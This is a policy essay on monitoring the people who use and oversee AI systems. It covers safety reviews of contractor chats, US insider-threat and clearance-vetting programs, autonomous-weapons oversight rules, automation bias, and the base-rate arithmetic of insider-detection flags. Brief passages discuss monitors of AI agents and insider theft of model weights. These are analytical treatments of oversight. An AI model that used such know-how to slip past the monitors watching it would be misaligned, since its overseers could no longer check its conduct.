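Anthropic has already carried out a large safety review of people's messages. About 50,000 contractors had been using its models with the blocking of dangerous biological requests switched off, and they had produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same setting had also turned off the logging of suspicious requests, so Anthropic had to look for misuse in the raw transcripts, running its Claude Sonnet 5 model over the contractors' side of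 the conversations. The review had a serious purpose, especially as outside vendors had vetted the contractors and many had inadequate screening. But without a narrow log of suspicious requests to start from, Anthropic searched every contractor's messages.

The safeguards that companies have described mostly restrict who reads the records. OpenAI sends human reviewers only the sessions that look problematic, and Microsoft's insider-risk software hides names from reviewers by default. Neither measure prevents a company from using a session to discipline an employee once someone has opened it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* asks for statistics on flagged staff only as far as employment and privacy law allows, but that limit applies to what companies report, not to what they may do to the people they flag.

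A total ban on reusing agent monitoring data to report on employees would be hard to defend. If a safety reviewer found an employee using an agent to steal model weights, few people would want the reviewer to keep quiet. But the reviewer has no such reason to tell a manager that somebody works slowly. A company could write a rule that names the offenses serious enough to report to investigators and the person who decides whether to report them. Without such a rule, employees who are told that humans see only "problematic" sessions cannot tell whether the word refers to the agent's behavior or their own.

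## Military user monitoring and security clearance vetting

People with US security clearances sign an agreement accepting that the government monitors what they do on its networks and may use the records against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. Under the rules in ODNI's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), the agreement covers unclassified networks and portable devices as well as classified systems. Engineers at an AI company, by contrast, may not know whether it will use its safety logs to discipline them.

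Soldiers and contractors who run AI systems on classified networks already work under these rules, and *AI Security Priorities* recommends that AI companies adopt rules closer to these. The US system is also much older and larger than any laboratory's, so there is a longer record of its failures.

### From WikiLeaks to keystroke records

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks, which published them. The White House said that a committee formed after the disclosures had proposed new oversight of classified networks. In October 2011 President Obama signed the resulting order, which made insider-threat programs compulsory. *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) applies to every agency that operates or uses classified networks and to contractors who use them.

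The order bars the bodies it creates from deterring or detecting disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. *WikiLeaks Prompts Stronger Safeguards for Classified Info*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls this clause a "gesture". The order's final clause gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so an employee who thinks a program is targeting whistleblowers has to rely on other laws.

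The technical requirements came later, in a 2014 directive. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force bulletin *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, the directive defines user activity monitoring as the ability to record a person's actions "at any time, on any device accessing U.S. Government information". Every agency should be able to record keystrokes, capture the full content of applications such as email and chat, take screenshots, follow a file after someone renames or moves it, and tie all of this to a specific user.

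One of these capabilities can catch what another misses. Suppose an analyst saves a copy of a classified report as "holiday photos" and pastes part of it into a chat window. A list of file names would not reveal the copy, but the file tracking would link it to the original, and the chat record would contain the pasted text.

Keystroke and application records can capture a soldier's chatbot prompts as easily as their emails. The agreements that cleared staff sign make no exception for AI tools such as the Pentagon's GenAI.mil. It is unclear whether the Defense Department routinely passes chatbot prompts to its insider-threat analysts, but an officer who asks a chatbot about a targeting system's weaknesses should probably assume that the department could pass the question on.

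Agencies must also let insider-threat staff see records from other offices. ODNI's list includes travel and foreign-contact reports, financial disclosures, polygraph results, payroll and disciplinary files, print logs and records of removable storage use. Combining records can make a weak clue useful. Printing late at night means little by itself, but it would interest investigators more if the same person had also hidden a foreign trip. Combining records can also hurt innocent people, because any long enough file will contain some odd coincidences.

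### The central analysis office

Each part of the Defense Department handles its own insider-threat cases through a team called a hub. Above the hubs is the DoD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC). According to DVIDS, the military's media service, the head of DCSA traced the center's creation to the leaks by Manning and Edward Snowden and to the September 2013 Washington Navy Yard shooting, in which a Navy contractor killed 12 people.

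A hub must report to the center any case that meets at least one of 13 thresholds. The thresholds go beyond leaks and include terrorism, sexual assault and other violence. According to DCSA's *DOD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC)*, the center analyzes the case and recommends a response, the hub acts on the recommendation, and the center follows the case until it is resolved.

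In practice, many incidents that met the reporting rules went unreported. The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of the DoD Component Insider Threat Reporting* (2022) examined 215 incidents at five hubs and found that 200 met the rules, but the hubs had reported only 115 of those. Some reports arrived within a day, while others took more than two years. The inspector general blamed the senior official in charge, who had set no deadlines and had nobody checking that hubs reported.

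The hubs knew about all 85 missing cases, so the cases do not show that 85 dangerous people went unwatched. But a central office exists to connect incidents that look minor on their own. If a sailor makes threats at one base and then moves to a job under another hub, the second hub may never learn of the threats.

The center has since turned to AI. In August 2025 its director, James Shappell, was due to discuss "AI-driven risk scoring" at INSA's *Coffee & Conversation with James Shappell* (2025), an event held by an association of intelligence contractors and officials. CDO Magazine's *DCSA Taps AI and Expert Judgment Tools to Spot Insider Threats* (2025) reports that he said there that the agency was consolidating its data to speed up detection but must "not lose the human in the loop". A scoring model can only rank the cases it receives, so it will still miss cases unless the hubs now report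 much more reliably than they did in 2022.

### Getting and keeping a clearance

Clearance vetting covers a person's life away from the network. An applicant completes a long questionnaire, and investigators check records and may interview people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then decides whether to grant access, using common guidelines on matters such as debt, drug use, criminal conduct and foreign ties. DCSA conducts about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, or around 2 million a year, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony from an official at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

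Vetting is slow. In the last quarter of fiscal 2025, cases in the highest tier took an average of 220 days against a goal of 75, and the investigation alone took 168, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which leads vetting reform. Agencies therefore let many people start work after a preliminary check. Thirteen agencies made more than 144,000 favorable preliminary decisions in 2025.

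Software now decides some of the simpler cases. A system called eVetting produced more than 102,000 favorable decisions across 34 agencies in 2025. The council says it applies business rules, which need not involve AI. Because those published decisions are all approvals, the main risk is that the software clears someone a human would have questioned, an error no applicant would complain about.

Until recently, the government repeated background investigations every five years for people with top-secret clearances and every ten for those with secret clearances (Vergun, *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*). DCSA retired these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)*. Continuous vetting, which replaced them, searches public records and criminal, terrorism and financial databases, and agencies can add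 their own data. An FBI service called Rap Back also notifies the employer if police arrest someone whose fingerprints the bureau holds. In February 2026, DCSA began extending that service more widely to contractors (DCSA, 2026).

DCSA had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders by January 2025, according to Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025). In September 2026 ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that about 948,000 people in industry were enrolled, around a quarter of the total. These figures don't fit easily with GAO's count of about 5.4 million people in the national security workforce in October 2022, though the counts may use different definitions. Coverage also varies, so the system may not check every enrolled person against every source.

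The Performance Accountability Council reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. For four million people, that would be about 45,000 alerts a quarter, or 180,000 a year. An actionable alert might concern an arrest for drunk driving or a serious debt, neither of which is direct evidence of espionage.

Staff first check that an alert is valid and concerns the right person. If so, investigators gather the facts, and an adjudicator decides whether the person can keep the clearance. The agency may suspend access in the meantime.

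If the government proposes to revoke a clearance, it must normally give written reasons. The holder can reply, hire a lawyer at their own expense and appeal to a panel. Defense contractors can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. But the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that an employment appeals board could not review the substance of a clearance decision, and courts have mostly declined to review such decisions since.

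These rights give little help to someone whose alert is still open, because there is no decision yet to appeal. Even an innocent person who keeps their clearance can miss an opportunity while they wait. According to ExecutiveGov, a contractor's security director told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new jobs or programs.

### What the auditors measured

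Agencies generally find continuous vetting useful. For *Federal Workforce* (2025), GAO surveyed 45 agencies that employ about 80 percent of federal staff, and all of them responded. At least 31 said that continuous vetting or related record checks had helped them, for instance by reducing risk or saving money. GAO also surveyed a sample of 626 contractors, and 48 percent responded.

The answers about risk were less enthusiastic, especially from contractors:

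| Effect of the vetting reforms on managing risk when bringing in new staff | Agencies | Contractors (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 51% | 22% |
| No change | 27% | 45% |
| Reduced | 9% | 8% |
| No basis to judge | 13% | 25% |

Contractors may be less impressed partly because they see less of the system. An estimated 35 percent had at least some difficulty getting information about investigations that followed an alert. The question was about the reforms as a whole and about new staff, whereas continuous vetting mainly monitors people who already have access. A security office can also feel better informed even if the vetting has not prevented any leaks.

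Better data could settle the matter, but much of the government's data is wrong. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) compared 305 official statistics from seven agencies with the underlying case records, where those existed. It found 118 inaccurate and another 73 incomplete, together 63 percent of the total. More than half of the inaccurate statistics were off by at least 50 percent. For example, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported 839 top-secret decisions for contractors in one quarter, while its case records showed 142. Agency officials said they had counted continuous vetting decisions that the instructions excluded.

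GAO checked the totals and could not tell whether the underlying records were true, so these errors don't mean that adjudicators cleared the wrong people. The most worrying gap is in the data on how long agencies take to remove someone's access after a valid alert that suggests an imminent threat. Agencies are supposed to report this time, but six of the seven had incomplete data. DCSA, the largest, said its computer systems do not record it.

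ODNI officials also told GAO that, apart from timeliness data, they do not use the data they collect to assess progress toward their goals. The overall goal, a "trusted workforce", is too broad to measure results against. So the government tracks how quickly it clears people much more closely than whether clearing and monitoring them prevents harm.

DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problems an average of three years earlier for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. The gap between periodic reviews explains much of this. If a problem can start at any time, the average wait for the next review is two and a half years when reviews come every five years, and five years when they come every ten. Late reviews would lengthen both waits, and in 2018 the government had a backlog of about 725,000 cases. The estimate is therefore plausible, but it doesn't show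 how much harm earlier detection prevents, since a debt discovered early may never have led to anything worse.

A more useful figure is the share of alerts about incidents that nobody had already reported, which the government now tracks, according to *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*. If a soldier has already told a supervisor about an arrest, the software adds little by finding it again. To measure harm, the government could compare misconduct among people it has enrolled with misconduct among similar people it has not. It can no longer do this for most clearance holders, but it plans to start enrolling people in low-risk jobs during fiscal 2027 and could enroll them in stages. The comparison would be more informative about ordinary misconduct than about espionage, since these employees rarely handle secrets.

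### The Teixeira leak

In April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had posted classified documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, on the chat service Discord. He had a top-secret clearance because he helped maintain networks that carried such material. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

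He kept his access even after his colleagues saw warning signs. In September 2022 a member of the unit saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and his supervisors told him to stop. A month later they ordered him to stop digging into intelligence after he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing. In January 2023 someone saw him viewing intelligence unrelated to his job.

The Air Force inspector general's report, published in December 2023, found that three people in Jack Teixeira's chain of supervision knew of as many as four suspicious incidents. Some members of the unit withheld the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general concluded that if any of them had come forward, officials would probably have restricted his access and shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

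The report also said that night crews could work for hours without supervision and that nobody monitored what they printed. Government standards had called since 2012 for insider-threat staff to have access to print logs. Better software might have caught Teixeira, but his supervisors already knew enough to act without it.

If reporting a young colleague is likely to end their career, people will wait until they are sure, and by then the colleague may have posted the documents online. A milder first response, such as limiting access for a week while someone asks questions, might produce more reports and would do less damage when the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

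As with Alfozan at OpenAI, network logs were more useful for building a case against Teixeira than for warning of the leak. The FBI's affidavit cited one log showing that he had viewed one of the leaked documents, and another showing that he had searched a classified network for the word "leak" on the day the first news stories appeared.

### How earlier spies were found

The Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center has compiled cases of espionage committed by Americans since 1947. Katherine Herbig's 2017 study for the center, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, covers more than 200 people. The center's studies link some cases to a personal crisis such as a divorce or money trouble, which is the best argument for checking finances continuously. But very few of the many cleared people who get divorced or fall into debt become spies.

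Other people exposed several of the most damaging spies:

- John Walker sold Navy secrets to the Soviet Union for about 17 years before his former wife reported him to the FBI in 1984.
- Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off for two decades. The bureau identified him after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for a file.
- Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside the Defense Intelligence Agency. A colleague voiced suspicions in 1996, but security staff dropped the matter and investigators did not connect her to a known leak until 2000.
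- Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, offered submarine secrets to a foreign country in 2020. That country gave his letter to the FBI.

None of these investigations began with a software alert, but most of the spying took place before the government required user activity monitoring, so the older cases cannot show whether monitoring would have worked. Agencies may also keep quiet about people their software catches, and the studies cover only spies who were eventually identified.

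Monitoring has more clearly succeeded at tracing leaks that have already happened. In 2017, after a news outlet showed officials a classified report, the National Security Agency found that six people had printed it. One of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had emailed the outlet from her work computer. The method resembles OpenAI's leak-hunting tool, but the print log narrowed the search much more than a record of everyone with access would have.

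### The nuclear Personnel Reliability Program

The most intensive US vetting applies to people who handle nuclear weapons. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, they need a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of their personnel files and an interview before they start. Commanders and medical staff then monitor them for problems, and can suspend or permanently remove ("decertify") them.

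*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) collects the program's annual figures. In 1975 the program covered 119,625 people and decertified 5,128 of them, or 4.3 percent. In 1990 it covered 66,510 and decertified 1,900, or 2.9 percent. Over the whole period it decertified about 66,000 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of decertifications, unreliable mental, physical or character traits for 20 percent, and alcohol for 11 percent. Most of the others were for court-martials and similar misconduct, poor attitude or negligence.

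Abrams attributes much of the fall in the rate to drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy that began in 1981. Fewer service members used drugs, so there were fewer to remove. The change suggests that testing combined with punishment that is certain can deter people, at least when the offense is common and, unlike copying secrets, shows up in a urine test.

Abrams also argues that the 1990 figures imply at least 1,900 unstable people in the nuclear forces at any one time. This goes too far, because the program removed people for a bad attitude or marijuana use as well as for mental illness. The number of removals depends on the rules as much as on the danger, and it does not show how many accidents or unauthorized acts the program prevented.

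The program also missed people. The Bangor submarine base in Washington state had 1,024 certified service members when a series of killings began in 1989. In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, a certified technician on a missile submarine, shot and killed two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk, then killed himself. The Navy later learned that others knew he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. As with Teixeira, the formal checks failed partly because people around him did not report what they knew.

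Stricter checks did not solve this problem. The Defense Science Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review* (2013) described the program as critically important but "mired in bureaucratic excesses". An airman who went to an off-base dentist for a routine filling had to be suspended until medical staff confirmed there was no problem, which could take three to five days. These suspensions seldom revealed a real cause for concern, and they gave people a reason to avoid treatment. Inspectors at one base recorded a major finding because identification stickers measured 1.5 inches instead of 2.

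The record-keeping drew attention away from the program's purpose. Inspectors concentrated on medical files and largely ignored how well people did their jobs. Suspensions and rejections also left units short of staff, and some said they needed 110 to 120 percent of their normal numbers in key fields to compensate. The remaining staff worked longer hours, which is a risk around nuclear weapons. The Pentagon has since rewritten the program's manual, so the dental rule may no longer apply. But the incentive behind it remains, because an inspector can prove that a form is wrong much more easily than anyone can document a supervisor's good judgment.

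There is far less public evidence about other countries' systems. Abrams found only fragments about other nuclear powers and no written description of the Soviet rules. The Soviet military chose its nuclear personnel partly for "sound" political backgrounds and gave most sensitive posts to ethnic Russians, who were barely half of the population. No published data show how many people it removed or whether the selection made its weapons safer.

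## How human-in-the-loop rules lead to monitoring the human

US policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each strike, though even senior officers have believed it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, said the policy required a human to authorize an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". A rule requiring approval would tie every strike to a named person's decision. Directive 3000.09 instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and people can exercise much of that judgment months before a weapon fires, when they design it, test it and decide where to use it.

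### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. Software may still find the targets, rank them and time the shot. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets on its own once someone has activated it. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning an operator can stop an engagement.

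Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement for urgent military need, and it doesn't apply to some supervised systems, such as those that shoot down missiles heading for a ship. Before fielding, the officials check that trained crews can understand the controls and know how to switch the weapon's functions off.

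The armed services must certify that operators have had this training, and staff must be able to audit the technology. The directive does not require them to record how long an operator looked at a target or how often the operator disagreed with the software. But "appropriate" is vague, and a record of what the operator saw and did will make it easier for a commander to defend a strike afterward.

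The directive covers weapons, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside it. CSIS wants the Pentagon to extend the definition to any software that can select and engage targets without further human action. That would bring more review by senior officials, and probably also training certificates and audits for analysts who don't operate weapons.

The Pentagon could make such changes in the update that the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered. The update was due in early September, with yearly reviews to follow, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. In October, officials told congressional auditors that the department's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow even its existing AI guidelines, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,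 report shows* (2026).

### The UN decision and the EU's AI Act

No treaty on autonomous weapons fills the gap. On November 21, 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening this one. Compliance with a future treaty requiring human control would be hard to prove, because the best evidence would be logs of operators' decisions, which armies treat as secret.

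The EU's AI Act doesn't cover purely military systems, but it is much more specific. Its oversight rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending and policing. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them. Under Article 26, an organization that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

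Most of these duties start in December 2027, but those for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as machinery, start on August 2, 2028. The Act sets no minimum decision time or maximum approval rate, so each organization has to work out how to show that its overseers are paying attention.

### Automation bias

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Researchers have measured this bias in several settings, and it can be large.

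In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments. Students flew a simulated aircraft, some with instruments alone and some with an additional computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event, students with the aid noticed it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

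Professionals also follow wrong suggestions from machines. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

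Weapon crews have made similar mistakes with far worse results. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. The crews could have held fire, so a human was formally in the loop.

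This evidence gives employers a good reason to check on overseers, since a person's presence is little proof of good oversight. It gives weaker support to any particular way of checking.

### Approval rates and decision times

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the machine's recommendations that a person rejects. Managers may take a very low rate as a sign of rubber-stamping, but they cannot interpret it without knowing how often the machine is wrong. Suppose three reviewers each see 10,000 recommendations:

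| | Machine's errors | Reviewer rejects | Approval rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, good machine | 100 | 90, all of them errors | 99.1% | 10 |
| Careless reviewer, good machine | 100 | 90, picked at random | 99.1% | about 99 |
| Mediocre reviewer, poor machine | 2,000 | 1,000, all of them errors | 90% | 1,000 |

The careful and careless reviewers have the same approval rate. The mediocre reviewer looks the most independent but lets through a hundred times as many errors as the careful one. If the employer sets a target for overrides, careless reviewers can meet it by rejecting a few recommendations at random.

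Short decision times are more informative than long ones. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that some spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts examine each target independently. If the 20-second figure is right, nobody studied the underlying intelligence before approving those targets. A four-minute decision would be much weaker evidence of a careful review, because the officer might have spent three of those minutes on the telephone, or might have known that software was timing the decision and waited before clicking.

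A short decision time may also be the fault of whoever set the pace. A reviewer who must clear 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each, without breaks. At a hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If a log recorded the decision but not the length of the queue, the short decision time would look like the reviewer's carelessness.

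### Planting errors on purpose

An employer learns more by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports already do this through threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, a message explains that it was a test. If not, the machine reports the miss.

Planted images can also keep people alert, because people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. In 2013 Wolfe's group tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners on simulated bags. The screeners also did worse when threats were rare, but improved after a short session with many threats and immediate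 feedback.

The same effect can inflate test scores. If an employer plants errors more often than real ones occur, reviewers may perform better during the test than they otherwise would.

Suppose a reviewer of an AI system's recommendations catches 90 of 100 planted errors. The reviewer's true catch rate is probably not exactly 90 percent, since a different hundred errors could have given a slightly different score. The Wilson method, a standard calculation, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 83 to 94 percent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in roughly 95 of every 100 such tests. A colleague who caught 85 of 100 might be just as good. If the reviewer had caught nine of only ten planted errors, the interval would run from about 60 to 98 percent, which is too wide to base a career decision on.

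The employer must also count how many correct recommendations the reviewer rejects, since someone who rejected everything would catch all 100 errors.

A confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that planted errors differ from real ones. A reviewer might catch every strike recommendation with the wrong coordinates and still fail to notice that a family lives at a correctly located target. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger, who studied threat image projection at airports, recommended in 2005 that employers pool a large number of results before judging any screener, and use a large and representative library of threats. Even then, planted images test only how well screeners read X-rays. In 2015, leaked results of undercover tests at US airports showed that testers had carried banned items through in 67 of 70 attempts, but those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including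 body scans and hand searches.

Planting errors is also riskier in a weapon system than at an airport. If a reviewer approves a fake target and no one has blocked the next step, a crew might fire at it. An army could limit the planted cases to exercises, but people may be more careful in an exercise than in the tenth hour of a real shift.

### Tracking eyes and bodies

Eye tracking can show whether an operator looked at the relevant part of the screen. An approval given without looking there was almost certainly careless, but an operator who did look may still have missed what was there. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for signs of cancer. Twenty didn't report the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

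Heart rate and eyelid movements can help to detect drowsiness, which is useful on a night shift. An employer can learn much less from them about judgment. An operator's heart might race because they have noticed something wrong or because they are frightened of the supervisor, and a calm operator may be confident or bored. Software that tried to infer the emotion would face the AI Act's ban on most emotion recognition at work. Body measurements are more useful for deciding when to offer someone a break than for showing that a strike was lawful.

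### When AI suppliers watch soldiers

An AI company that promises to keep its models out of certain military uses also has a reason to watch the people using them. In February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs its own safety systems and keeps staff with security clearances "in the loop". Those systems include classifiers, which are programs that check how people use a model, and OpenAI can update them. The company says this setup lets it verify that nobody crosses its red lines, which include a ban on using its models to direct autonomous weapons.

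OpenAI's published contract language bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 doesn't require human approval of every strike, so the clause forbids less than it may first appear to. OpenAI therefore relies on the cloud restriction and its classifiers for much of the protection.

A classifier has to process what soldiers type to evaluate it. Cleared staff sign agreements that cover monitoring by the government, but this monitoring also involves a private company's software. It is unclear how long OpenAI keeps soldiers' prompts, whether its staff can see who typed them, and whether they would report a soldier who seemed to be breaking the law. Prompts about a planned operation would also be valuable to a spy, so an engineer who can read them is an insider too and would need monitoring.

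OpenAI argues that without this access, its limits would be hard to enforce. Its rival Anthropic had refused to drop restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and demanded that its models be available for "all lawful purposes". According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*, the Pentagon accepted functionally identical conditions from OpenAI within hours. OpenAI believes its safeguards are stronger than those in Anthropic's original contract, and has told the government that it opposes Anthropic's label.

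The military objects that a company could cut off a tool in the middle of an operation, or overrule an elected government about which lawful missions to carry out. For similar reasons, CSIS argues that the government should own the software that coordinates its drones, so that a chief executive's decision cannot affect it. The White House's June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". With limited exceptions, it also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads this instruction as aimed at companies that keep limiting government use.

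The memorandum's wording leaves open whether a supplier may use a classifier to block forbidden requests. If the phrase about approval applies to the whole list, a supplier may block them as long as the government has agreed. If it applies only to modifications, a supplier may not have the power to block anything that troops depend on. Under either reading, a supplier can still record requests, so the memorandum may lead companies to log requests instead of blocking them. Soldiers would keep access to the tool, but companies would collect more information about them and prevent less misuse. A company that found a violation in the logs would also have to raise it with a customer that can cancel its contract.

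### Protection or blame

A good log can protect an operator. If a crew member warned that a target looked wrong and a superior ordered the strike anyway, the log might be the only proof of the warning. It can also show that a decision was reasonable given what the person knew. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. A log would have shown that he consulted several sources and that they agreed, which is about as much care as any approval record could capture, but the decision was still wrong. He immediately told his commander that he was responsible.

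Others have taken the blame for failures they only partly caused. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. A camera pointed at Vasquez showed her looking down, and records from a streaming service showed a program had been playing on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Federal crash investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also found that Uber had supervised its operators poorly. The company rarely reviewed the footage from its cameras, which could have revealed the problem earlier.

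Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Logs can make this worse because they usually record more about the operator than about the people who chose the software, set the workload or ignored earlier warnings. Vasquez was at fault, but the recordings could also have saved Herzberg's life if a manager had watched them in time and taken Vasquez off the road.

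An organization can make its records fairer by also logging what the machine displayed, its confidence score, how many cases were waiting and who set the pace. Operators and their lawyers need access to the log too. If only the employer can search it, the employer can present the two seconds in which someone clicked "approve" and leave out the six earlier times the same person reported that the system was unreliable.

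## How many insiders detection can find, and how many innocent people it flags

Someone has to decide whose logs to read closely, and that decision often starts with a monitor's flag. Three numbers determine how likely a flagged person is to be a harmful insider:

- *b* is the base rate of harmful insiders among the people watched.
- *d*, the detection rate, is the share of harmful insiders whom the monitor flags.
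- *f*, the false-positive rate, is the share of innocent people whom it flags.

Harmful insiders with a flag make up *b* × *d* of everyone watched, and innocent people with a flag make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. The share of flagged people who are guilty, called the precision, is therefore:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In a hypothetical laboratory, two of the 5,000 staff are harmful insiders. Its monitor flags 90 percent of harmful insiders and 1 percent of innocent staff. On average it will flag 1.8 insiders (0.9 × 2) and about 50 innocent people (0.01 × 4,998). Its precision (the share of flagged people who are harmful insiders) is 1.8 divided by 51.8, or about 3.5 percent, so roughly 28 of every 29 flagged people are innocent.

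Making the monitor sensitive enough to catch every insider would raise its precision only to 3.8 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent instead would raise it to 26 percent, because the laboratory has 2,499 innocent employees for every harmful one. The laboratory also can't calculate the precision in advance because it doesn't know how many insiders it has, and it may have none, in which case all 50 flags would be false.

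Most of the same monitor's alerts would be right if it were used to detect something common. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 staff store work files in personal cloud accounts. The monitor would flag 225 of them and about 48 other people, a precision of 83 percent. *ADR* (2026) describes a company's monitor of AI agents in which 34 percent of the alerts that reached human reviewers were right and 49 percent were false. The share that were right may be that high because the monitor mostly found common mistakes, the most frequent being exposed passwords and keys. An employer that buys a monitor because of such figures may find that a much smaller share of its alerts are right when it is used to look for spies, who are rarer.

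### Flags add up over a year

Monitoring software scores people repeatedly. Suppose a better monitor wrongly flags an innocent employee on only 0.1 percent of days. If each day is independent of the others, the chance of getting through 250 working days without a flag is 0.999^250, or about 78 percent. The remaining 22 percent of innocent staff, about 1,100 people, would receive at least one false flag a year.

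In practice, false flags probably cluster on certain people. The monitor would still raise about 1,250 a year, but if they all fell on 100 people with unusual jobs, each of those people would get about a dozen on average. Some designs could make the clustering worse. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) describes software that needs less evidence to flag an employee it rates as less trustworthy. An employee's earlier flags, true or false, also affect how easily the software flags them again. Unless it restores trust after a false flag, a wrongly flagged employee will be easier to flag the next time.

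Daily scoring also gives the monitor more chances to catch a real insider. If it has a 10 percent chance of detecting a theft on any one day, and the thief copies files on 20 days, it has an 88 percent chance of detecting the theft at least once, again assuming independent days. If the thief copies a model's weights in one afternoon, the monitor has only one chance to detect it.

### What the polygraph review found

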